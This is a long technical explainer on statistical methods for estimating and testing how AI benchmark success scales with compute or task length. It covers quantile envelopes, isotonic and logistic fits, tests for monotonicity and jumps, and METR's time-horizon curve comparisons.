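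They estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of tuned models at a given level of compute do not exceed, to find what a developer with that much compute could achieve with good tuning. The fit minimises a smoothed version of the pinball loss. The pinball loss is 0.98r for a model that scores r above the curve and 0.02r for one that scores r below it, so a model above the curve counts 49 times as much as one the same distance below.

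A curve through the highest scores would have been too sensitive to outliers. One tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why, but they note that such isolated results can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked test questions.

They compared four ways of estimating the quantile:

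- a constant that ignores compute
- a separate constant for each of several bins of compute
- a sigmoid with a free floor and ceiling
- an I-spline in log-odds.

They divided the leaderboard models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next. The calibration error is the gap between 98% and the share of models that fell at or below the curve, measured within bins of compute. The results are averages over three pairs of periods and six benchmarks.

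| Curve | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 4.12% | 3.60% |
| Bins | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 1.66% | 2.81% |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 1.83% | 2.41% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 1.84% | 2.21% |

The I-spline fitted its own period slightly better than the sigmoid did, but in the next period their pinball losses are almost identical, and the sigmoid's calibration error is lower by only 0.2 percentage points, with no error bar. Calibration error is a weak test by itself. A curve drawn at 100% everywhere would have every model at or below it, so it would miss the 98% target by only 2.0 points, less than any of the four curves. The pinball loss penalizes such a curve more heavily, since a single model scoring 40% would add 0.012, more than twice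 the sigmoid's average loss.

The result is a good reason to use a sigmoid for the upper envelope of a large, mixed population of tuned models, but it is much weaker evidence about how one task or one model family behaves. Each score is a benchmark average, and the quantile then pools many families. Both steps can smooth out sharp rises that occur at different amounts of compute. For example, a family whose success jumps from 10% to 50% would not affect the envelope if another family already scored 60% with the same compute.

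The data also contain fewer distinct compute values than the number of models suggests. In each period, only 9 to 18 base models had ten or more tuned versions on the leaderboard. In the earliest period, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B accounted for more than two thirds of these models' tuned versions. Thousands of points at a few compute values give a very good estimate of the curve's height there, but little information about its shape in between, where a spline might have differed from a sigmoid.

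Zhang and colleagues scored the curves only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped, so the test did not involve forecasts for larger models. They repeated the comparison on commercial frontier models with known compute, using Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The sigmoid and the I-spline again looked much the same. In separate leaderboard data on frontier models, they found no gain from extra compute on two mathematics benchmarks.

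Even the envelope's crossing point may change over time. On four of the six benchmarks, the calibration error stayed within about two points from one period to the next, but on the hardest MATH problems newer models exceeded the old curve too often. In a second fit, to model size and release date, the 0.98 quantile for 13-billion-parameter models on those problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so the model size needed to reach 50% would have fallen sharply.

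Zhang and colleagues found the reversals among base models, where more compute came with a lower score, when they compared official releases across families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These families differ in much more than compute. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, larger base models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones, although the envelope of tuned models rose with size. Base models were close to the envelope on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A monotone curve through the base models would turn the reversals into plateaus, and a reader could easily mistake differences between families for a threshold in compute.

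Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the envelope with less testing. It picks the models that most reduce uncertainty in the fitted sigmoid relative to their size, while keeping some in every range of compute. It recovered nearly the same curve with about 20% of the full testing budget, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR. This reduction depends partly on the sigmoid being the right shape. Checking for a second rise or a jump would require testing more models where the fitted sigmoid already shows little uncertainty.

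### Replacing the curve with a learned predictor

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of a fixed formula. Their network, NeuNeu, has 19.5 million parameters and learns from earlier training runs how accuracy tends to develop. It replaces the second stage of the two-stage method, in which a logistic curve converts a model's loss into accuracy on a task. A single logistic curve cannot describe accuracy that rises on some tasks and falls on others as loss improves. Fitting a separate curve to each task allows for both directions, but each curve can still only rise or only fall.

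NeuNeu takes a model's accuracy at past checkpoints, the compute between them, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 pieces of ordinary text. It predicts five quantiles of the accuracy at a chosen later point. Its training data came from 144 public runs, which covered six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. Each run had results on 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves.

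The tests used runs outside NeuNeu's training data, including runs with a new random seed, runs on a new dataset, and runs of models from other families with up to 12 billion parameters. One of these models, OLMo-Hybrid-7B, has a different architecture from all the models in the training data. NeuNeu received the first 20% of each run and predicted the rest.

| Measure | NeuNeu | Logistic curve |
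|---|---|---|
| Average error in accuracy (percentage points) | 1.99 | 3.56 |
| Pairs of runs ranked correctly by final accuracy | 76.6% | 63.7% |

The range between NeuNeu's 10% and 90% quantiles contained 77.6% of the true values, close to the intended 80%. NeuNeu also predicted results on 13 tasks withheld from its training better than logistic curves fitted directly to those tasks.

The logistic curve had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But each task had a single curve for all runs, so two models with the same loss always got the same predicted accuracy. NeuNeu's predictions used each model's accuracy so far. A version of NeuNeu given only past accuracies, not loss, achieved roughly 90% of the improvement. Much of the logistic curve's error may therefore come from leaving out the run's history, rather than from having the wrong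 shape. A logistic curve adjusted to the first 20% of each run would have made the comparison fairer.

More flexibility did not help by itself. The broken power law with one break, which also received the true loss, had larger errors than the logistic curve on six of the ten benchmarks that the paper lists separately. On ARC-Easy, for example, its error was 6.5 points and the logistic curve's was 5.0. Both formulas had about four times as much error on the unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar ones.

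NeuNeu assumes that new runs will resemble the ones it was trained on. It does not assume that accuracy rises, and it has no midpoint or slope to interpret as a threshold. An analyst could trace its predictions forward to find where they cross 50%. But the reported errors are averages over many checkpoints, most of them probably where accuracy changes gradually, so a predictor could have a low average error and still place a sudden rise at the wrong time.

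## Testing for monotonicity, logistic shape and jumps

Success rates can rise steadily with compute without following a logistic curve or jumping. An isotonic fit never falls and a logistic fit never jumps, whatever the data, so neither fit alone can show whether its own assumption holds. To test an assumption, the analyst has to compare a fit that makes it with one that doesn't.

### Is success monotone?

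To test for monotonicity, the analyst compares the isotonic fit with the observed rates themselves, which can go up or down freely:

D = 2 × (log-likelihood of the observed rates − log-likelihood of the isotonic fit)

D is zero if the observed rates are in order, and it grows with the size of any reversals. In the running example, six models pass 1, 7, 6, 8, 16 and 19 of 20 attempts. The only reversal is the drop from 7 to 6, and D is 0.11.

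A small D does not show that success rises, because a flat line is monotone too. *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables* (2014) describes how to split the evidence into a part for a trend and a part against monotonicity. A flat line at the overall success rate of 47.5% has a deviance of 52.9, where deviance is twice the loss in log-likelihood compared with the six observed rates. The isotonic fit reduces this by 52.8, which is the evidence for a trend. The remaining 0.1 is D, the evidence against monotonicity.

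The analyst can use simulation to estimate how large the first part, the isotonic curve's improvement over the flat line, would be by chance. *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) gives the steps for measurements with normal errors, and the same steps work for pass-or-fail counts. The analyst simulates many datasets from the flat line, fits both the flat line and the isotonic curve to each, and counts how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data. For six equally capable models, the 5% cutoff is about 5.5 under large-sample theory, so an improvement of 52.8 leaves no reasonable doubt that success rises overall.

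The cutoff for D is harder to set because it depends on the unknown true rates. Equal rates produce the most accidental reversals, and for six equal rates the 5% cutoff is about 9.1. When success rates are near 50%, a reversal between a single pair of neighbouring models pushes D above this cutoff only if the larger model passes about ten fewer of its 20 attempts than the smaller one. If the smaller passed 15 and the larger 5, D would be 10.5.

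The test therefore detects only drastic declines when there are few attempts. In the example, success falls by 5 percentage points between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, with a standard error of 15 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 24. To show that success does not fall by more than, say, five points, a researcher needs a much narrower interval, not just a non-significant D.

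Checking pairs of AI models one by one makes false alarms more likely, and six models make 15 pairs. *Gaining power in multiple testing of interval hypotheses via conditionalization* (2018) gives an example from an intelligence test, where the chance of answering a question correctly should rise with the score on the other questions. One question had 21 pairs of score groups, and four pairs were in the wrong order. The worst had a p-value of 0.010, which becomes 0.21 after multiplying by the number of comparisons. The paper's less severe correction multiplies by four here, which gives 0.04.

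### Thousands of questions tested one at a time

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied the test based on D to individual benchmark questions. Their method, BSDProbe, collects 20 responses to each question from each of six models. They simulated 200,000 datasets from each of 217 monotone sets of success rates, took the largest p-value across the sets, and flagged every question where it was 0.05 or less. They repeated this for three groups of models: Qwen3, Qwen2.5, and a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models.

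| Benchmark | Flagged, Qwen3 | Flagged, Qwen2.5 | Flagged, mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| PopQA (short factual answers) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |

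A test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of monotone questions, so the lowest figures are weak evidence of real declines. The GPQA figures are far too high to be sampling error, but consistent guessing may explain them. The smallest models in all three groups scored between 24% and 29% on GPQA, where guessing earns 25%. A model that can't solve a question may still give the same answer nearly every time. If six models each picked one of four options at random and repeated it in all 20 responses, some smaller model would be right and a larger one wrong on 73% of questions. The test would flag all of those questions, although none of the models would have lost an ability.

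Some of the flagged questions had the wrong answer in the key. One GSM8K question asks how many reports somebody staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM at 30 every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but the key has 360, which would be right for 11:00 AM. From smallest to largest, the Qwen3 models answered 360 in 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of 20 attempts. The three largest answered 1,800 every time. D is 81 for this question. The isotonic fit to these counts is a flat line at 23%, so it shows neither the rise to 95% nor the fall to zero.

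These results provide little evidence about whether success rises with compute, because Hu and colleagues ordered the models by their accuracy on each benchmark. For Qwen3 on MATH, that put the 8-billion-parameter model before the 4-billion one and the 32-billion model before the 14-billion one. Those pairs differed in accuracy by only 0.14 and 0.02 percentage points, but the differences were larger in the mixed group. On PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34% and GLM-4-9B scored 24%, so ordering by size would show success falling by more than ten points between them, a drop that ordering by score turns into a rise.

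Ordering models by score guarantees that the benchmark average never falls, so the test can only find questions on which the models rank differently from how they rank overall, which is useful for finding faulty questions. Testing monotonicity in compute requires ordering the models by compute, without looking at their scores. Within one family trained on the same amount of text, ordering by size gives the same order. Hu and colleagues also took each order from the same responses they tested, and their calibration treats that order as if it were known in advance.

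### How often real trends are regular

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looks at whole tasks instead of single questions. It takes 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and plots performance against the models' loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, which the paper defines as performance being close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

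The other 28 tasks were irregular in several ways. On some, models got worse as loss improved, and on others performance changed direction. Some had very noisy trends or no visible trend. The rest were "breakthrough" tasks, where performance rose sharply and a sigmoid described it better than the straight line did. So not all 28 violate monotonicity, and the breakthrough tasks may suit a logistic curve well. Lourie and colleagues were asking whether small models could predict the performance of large ones, and a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate before it starts to rise.

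Irregularity also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. A second study included ten of the same tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but improved cleanly in the second, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss, but the trend was clearer over the first study's wider range. A test of monotonicity may therefore fail, or a trend may be too weak to detect, because of the test format or the choice of models.

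### Is the curve logistic?

The logistic curve fitted to the running example has a deviance of 7.2 on four degrees of freedom (six success rates minus two fitted parameters). If the logistic form were correct, the deviance would exceed 7.2 about 13% of the time according to the chi-square distribution, so the test does not reject the logistic form.

The isotonic fit has a deviance of only 0.1. Subtracting it from 7.2 leaves 7.1, the part of the misfit that some other rising curve could remove. The subtraction excludes misfit caused by reversals, which no rising curve fits. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) also uses isotonic regression as the nonparametric alternative to a specified set of means.

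The difference of 7.1 has no standard chi-square distribution, since the number of distinct values in an isotonic fit varies from one dataset to the next. The analyst can calibrate it by simulation:

1. Fit the logistic curve and the isotonic regression, and record the difference between their deviances.
2. Simulate 20 new attempts for each model from the fitted logistic curve.
3. Refit both curves to the simulated results and record the new difference.
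4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one.

The bootstrap fails for isotonic error bars, but that doesn't affect this test because the simulated results come from a smooth logistic curve. The p-value cannot be much above 0.13 here, since the difference never exceeds the logistic deviance.

With 100 attempts per model and unchanged success rates, every deviance is five times as large, so the logistic deviance becomes 36.0 and the isotonic deviance 0.6. If the logistic curve were correct, a deviance of 36 or more would occur about three times in ten million, so these data would be decisive evidence against it.

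A tester collecting those extra attempts should expect a weaker result, because the observed rates would probably move closer to the curve. Chance alone adds about 4 to the deviance, one for each degree of freedom, and subtracting that leaves 3.2 as a fair estimate of the real misfit at 20 attempts. If that estimate is right, the tester needs about 75 attempts per model for an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic form at the 5% level.

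Those attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 100 attempts were 25 at each of four tasks, chosen separately for each model, and the outcomes of any two attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of each success rate would then be 13 times as large as for independent attempts. Dividing 36 by 13 gives 2.8, which is less than the value expected from chance alone, so overdispersion alone could explain the misfit.

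### When to trust the chi-square figure

The chi-square approximation can be badly wrong. Wichmann and Hill compared it with simulations from known curves. With six stimulus levels, 50 trials at each and most success rates close to 100%, the approximation missed 60% of the datasets that the simulated cutoff rejected. With 240 levels and only two trials at each, it wrongly rejected about 90% of the datasets it should have accepted, despite 480 trials in total. They recommended always using simulation instead.

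García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2025), in *Goodness-of-fit Tests for Categorical Models of Psychological Processes*, found that these errors have predictable causes, one of which is tiny expected counts. If a curve predicts 0.01 failures for some model, that model will almost certainly have none and will add almost nothing to the deviance. They therefore recommend subtracting one degree of freedom for every expected count of successes or failures that is 0.06 or smaller. In one of their simulations, the uncorrected test rejected only 0.25% of correct curves instead of the intended 5%, and a test that strict about rejecting will also miss many wrong curves. The correction brought the rate back to about 5%.

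The other cause is too few trials per level. They advise at least ten at every level and an average of more than 40. The running example has 20 attempts per model, which meets the minimum but is below the recommended average. Its expected counts are all at least 1.7, so four degrees of freedom is right. The earlier example with scores of 0, 2, 10, 18, 20 and 20 needs the correction because its fitted curve predicts only about 0.015 failures for the largest model. This leaves three degrees of freedom instead of four.

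A curve can also have an acceptable total deviance and still be systematically wrong. Wichmann and Hill fitted a Weibull curve to ten blocks of 50 trials from a visual experiment. The deviance was 8.3, close to the middle of the simulated distribution. But the curve was too low where it predicted low success rates and too high where it predicted high ones. The correlation between the errors and the predictions was −0.61, and only 0.15% of simulated datasets had a correlation that low, so they rejected the Weibull curve.

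A correlation detects only errors that change steadily along the curve. In the earlier example of a single jump, with scores of 4, 4, 4, 16, 16 and 16 out of 20, smaller errors at the ends of the curve offset the two large ones beside the jump, so the correlation is close to zero. The deviance is 9.7, with a p-value just under 0.05. The squared-gap measure used earlier gave a p-value of 0.06, but it isn't important which side of 0.05 the result falls on.

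Rejecting the logistic form doesn't identify the right one, because the misfit might come from a fixed floor or ceiling, a second rise or a jump. Failing to reject it doesn't show that the curve is logistic either, since the test may be unable to tell similar curves apart. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) found it almost impossible to distinguish a logistic model from a probit one with 100 observations, although the same tests had high power to detect a missing dependence on earlier outcomes.

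### Is there a jump?

The data cannot show where a jump occurs between two neighbouring models, as *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) notes. Nor can they show that there is a jump at all, because a steep enough continuous curve fits the same results, however many attempts each model makes.

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) discusses a more general version of this problem, in which new observations can fall anywhere along the axis. Economists often look for a jump at a known cutoff, such as the test score that sends a pupil to summer school. If a statistical test wrongly reports a jump at most 5% of the time, however steep the true continuous curve is, then it can detect a real jump at most 5% of the time, because for any jump, some continuous curve looks almost identical. The problem disappears if the researcher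 can limit in advance how steep the curve may be on either side of the cutoff.

What a tester can do is reject a stated maximum slope. If success never rises by more than s per decade of compute, two models d decades apart can differ by at most s·d. The tester compares the observed difference with that limit:

z = (p₂ − p₁ − s·d) / SE, where SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In the running example, the model at 10^24 FLOP passed 40% of its attempts and the one at 10^25 passed 80%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.012 + 0.008), or 14 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from 12 to 68 points. Testing the hypothesis that the slope is at most 10 points per decade of compute gives a z of 2.1 and a one-sided p-value of 0.017. For a maximum of 25 points, z is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.14, so the test does not reject that hypothesis. With 100 attempts per model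 and the same rates, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and the p-value for the 25-point maximum would be 0.009.

More attempts on these two models could never reject a maximum slope above 40 points per decade, because a straight line between them has a slope of 40. Rejecting such a maximum would require testing another model at a compute level between theirs.

### Choosing the steepest gap after looking

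Those p-values are too small if the tester picked this gap because it was the steepest. Suppose the true success rate rises in a straight line from 5% at 10^21 FLOP to 95% at 10^26, or 18 points per tenfold increase in compute, and each model makes 20 attempts. The gap between 10^24 and 10^25 would then be at least 40 points in about 9% of experiments. But at least one of the five gaps would be that large in about a third of experiments, so a 40-point gap is weak evidence against a straight line if the tester looked for the largest. With 100 attempts per model, a straight line would produce a gap that large anywhere in only about 0.2% of experiments.

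*Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten, 2019) addresses this bias in long sequences of measurements, where software first finds the points at which the average seems to change. An ordinary z-test at one of those points is invalid because the point was chosen using the same data. Their test calculates how often a change at least that large would appear by chance among datasets in which the software would have chosen the same points. Earlier tests of this kind also held fixed other features of the data, such as the direction of every change, which made real changes harder to detect.

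With six models, simpler remedies are enough. The tester can simulate results from the straight line or another smooth curve, record the largest gap each time, and compare the largest observed gap with that distribution. Multiplying the p-value by the number of gaps is cruder but easier. With 20 attempts, this raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.085, so the test no longer rejects even a maximum slope of 10 points per decade. The tester can also retest the two models on either side of the gap on new tasks, if the analysis leaves out the results that drew attention to the gap.

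*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how easily the largest gap can be mistaken for evidence of emergence. The paper predicted that models' emotional calibration would improve gradually with size. It took the largest difference between neighbouring models in each of four families, found that all four exceeded a preset limit, and concluded that the prediction was "definitively falsified". But a gradual trend also produces large differences between neighbours when the models are far apart in size, so the limit needed to depend on the spacing.

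The paper also fitted power laws to three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It treated R² (the share of variation the line explains) values of 0.76 to 0.86 as a sign of jumps. Three points cannot support that conclusion, because three unrelated random numbers would give an R² of at least 0.86 about a quarter of the time, and a real power law with some noise could easily give a lower value. The authors plan to add models with 1 and 14 billion parameters, which would help more than any further analysis of the first three.

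### Which new measurements help

The tester can narrow down where the rise happens only by adding models near it. A model at 10^24.5 FLOP would divide the tenfold gap in the example into two gaps of about 3.2 times. If the whole rise fell into one of them, the tester could train another model in the middle of that gap, and so on. After three new models, the remaining gap would be a factor of 1.33 in compute. A 40-point rise within it would imply a slope of at least 320 points per tenfold increase in compute somewhere, which is much too steep for most of the smooth curves that analysts fit, though the rise could still be continuous.

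Adding models can help more than adding attempts, even for locating a gradual rise. Hu and colleagues measured how far the midpoint of each question's isotonic curve moved when they removed some of the Qwen3 data. With only five responses from each of the six models, the midpoint moved by an average of 2% to 8% of the axis, depending on the benchmark. With all 20 responses from only three models, it moved by 14% to 17%, despite there being twice as many responses in total.

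More attempts help test the logistic form on the models already trained, but how much they help depends on how the tester divides them among tasks. The table assumes a true success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task.

| 100 attempts on one model | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 4 tasks, 25 attempts each | 18.0 |
| 20 tasks, 5 attempts each | 8.7 |
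| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 5.0 |

Even an infinite number of attempts at the four tasks would only reduce the error to 17.7 points. Adding new tasks is therefore a better way to estimate the average success rate. Repeated attempts are still needed to find out whether individual tasks switch abruptly from failure to success.

Testing a claim about compute, and not just about two particular models, requires more training runs with different seeds. Suppose half of all runs at 10^24 FLOP learn a task, and so do half of all runs at 10^25 FLOP. With one run at each level, there is a 25% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds. With three runs at each level, the chance that all the smaller models fail and all the larger ones succeed is 1.6%.

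Small models may also need more careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of hyperparameters, settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. With only four combinations at each size, they saw no regular relation between scale and loss. The relation was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one.

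They measured loss, not success rates, but the same imbalance could distort a graph of success rates. Badly tuned small models would score too low, and the rise would look later or steeper than it is. If some models were tuned better than others, success could also seem to fall as compute grew.

The best measurements for estimating a curve differ from the best ones for testing it. *Efficient initial designs for binary response data* describes designs that estimate the two parameters of an S-curve as precisely as possible. These designs put all the attempts at just two levels, where the success rates are 12.8% and 87.2% for a probit curve, or 17.6% and 82.4% for a logistic curve. With only two levels, a two-parameter curve passes exactly through both observed rates whenever they differ and neither is 0 or 1, so the deviance is zero whatever the true shape is. Testing the shape therefore requires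 models at other levels of compute.

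## What happened when the methods were compared on METR's task-length data

Analysts have tried nearly all of these curves on one public dataset, the results of AI models on the software tasks METR uses to estimate "time horizons". METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled professional needs to do it, which ranges from about a second to 30 hours, and records whether each model passes or fails. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the crossing point where its fitted success rate falls to 50%, expressed as a task length.

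The horizontal axis measures task difficulty, not compute, and each curve describes one finished AI model. A steep drop at one hour would mean that the model succeeds much less often on hour-long tasks than on slightly shorter ones, but it would not show whether the ability to do hour-long tasks appeared suddenly as developers scaled up. Logistic, isotonic and spline fits still work, with the same weaknesses, because reversing the axis turns a falling curve into a rising one. With more than 200 tasks along the axis, the data also suit a comparison of curves much better than the compute data do.

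### METR's two-parameter fit

METR fits a separate logistic curve to each AI model:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At an 80% success rate, the bracketed term equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

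The roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones. It computes error bars by resampling families, then tasks within families, then attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon when METR reviewed its method in March 2026. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the success rate is 37% at 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks, and reaches 10% only at about 480 hours. The data therefore cover only the upper part of the curve, and results on easy tasks strongly affect where it crosses 50%.

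A software mistake showed how much the slope of the logistic curve, β, can affect the 50% horizon. Until March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. A curve that passes through 80% at one hour reaches 50% at four hours if β is 1, but at ten hours if β is 0.6. The penalty therefore lengthened the 50% horizon for strong AI models, which pass most of the tasks, and tended to shorten it for weak ones. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

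METR also ran an experiment in which it replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without stray failures on easy tasks, the maximum-likelihood curve was much steeper. Observers' lapses distort curves in perception experiments in the same way, but here the distortion gave the worse record a longer 50% horizon. Among the AI models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a large drop, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

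### Twelve curves for one AI model

METR compared its standard fit with eleven alternatives. Several allow for more failures on easy tasks. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so predicted success never exceeds 99.5%. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches its limits very slowly. Where a logistic curve predicts 0.1% failures, a Cauchy curve with the same midpoint and the same slope at that midpoint predicts about 6%. METR also tried least squares, which gives stray failures less influence, and a likelihood that treats attempts at the same task as correlated.

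Four of the alternatives take the shape of the curve from the data: isotonic regression, a monotone spline with 15 knots, a local linear fit that used the nearest half of the data at each point, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. The curves from the last two can rise as well as fall as tasks get longer.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard curve, and many gave a longer 80% horizon. For other AI models, the choice of curve generally made less difference.

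Sampling error was a much bigger problem than the choice of curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. The selection of tasks mattered about as much as the curve. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. When METR asked Anthropic, the model's developer, it said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

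METR tested how well each curve predicted by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to an AI model's remaining results and predicting its results on the missing family. If only single tasks were left out, their near-copies could influence the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models did best on both squared error and log loss. METR arrived at this curve by pulling each model's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. The separate slope estimates apparently contained more noise than useful information. Local linear fitting, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits came next, with about equal scores.

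Errors in the task lengths also affect the comparison. According to METR's analysis, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Such errors flatten the fitted curve, which tends to lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon. The longest recorded task lengths are also likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are.

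METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The first two columns below follow from the corrected figures and percentage changes METR reports for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
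| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11 h | 1 h 17 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h | 1 h 8 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |

The corrected 50% horizons differ by only 15%, so part of the apparent disagreement between curves may come from errors in the measured task lengths. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The local linear fits sometimes failed to cross 50% on the noisier data, so METR could not correct the horizon estimated from those fits.

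### A spline shared by 26 AI models

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took the shared-slope logistic as the fit to beat. They used 228 tasks from 79 families and results from 26 AI models. Their first fit replaces the logarithm of task length with a monotone spline:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

The ability α is different for each AI model, but β and the spline f, which converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI, are the same for all of them. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic.

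The second fit comes from item-response theory, the statistics of test questions and test takers. It gives each task its own difficulty, equal to f plus one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. The success curve averages over those deviations. This fit also allows repeated attempts at the same task to be correlated.

Nguyen and Fithian split the families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scores, each averaged over tasks in three different ways, for a total of 12 measures. Two of the scores evaluate the horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. If the true success rate at some length is r, the average penalty is 0.8(1 − r) when that length is inside the horizon and 0.2r when it is outside. These are equal when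 r is 80%, so the expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is set at the length where the true success rate is 80%.

Both of their fits had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because every measure is calculated from predictions for the same tasks, and the Brier score is an average of the horizon scores over all success levels. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the three fits are nearly identical.

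The improvement was concentrated there because the fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within that range, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A logistic curve has to fall steadily with the logarithm of task length, so it could not match the flat stretch. Correcting this moved the 50% horizons of some models outside METR's original 95% intervals.

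A flat stretch can also make a small gain in ability look like a surge when progress is measured only by time horizon. Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.2 units between 2 and 30 minutes, and by one unit with each doubling of task length elsewhere. An AI model with a horizon of 2 minutes that gains 0.2 units of ability would reach a horizon of 30 minutes, a 15-fold increase. The same gain would add only about nine minutes to the horizon of a model that started at one hour.

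The flat stretch may be specific to these tasks. Including it helped predict results for task families left out of the fit, which suggests that it is more than noise in a few results, but those families come from the same suite. METR points out that the results depend heavily on which kinds of tasks happen to be common at a given length.

### Why sharing the spline helped

METR's monotone splines had not beaten the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI model. One model's results contain little information about most of the curve. Opus 4.6 passes nearly all tasks of a few minutes, so its results give little evidence about whether a 15-minute task is harder than a 4-minute one. GPT-4's results give better evidence about that, but it fails nearly all the long tasks, so its results give little evidence about how those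 differ in difficulty. A shared spline takes its shape at each task length from the models whose success rates at that length are not close to 0 or 1.

Sharing one spline across the AI models also takes far fewer parameters than fitting a separate spline to each. The shared-slope logistic has 27 parameters, one ability for each of the 26 models and a single slope. A shared spline adds only a handful more, whereas separate splines would add that many for each model.

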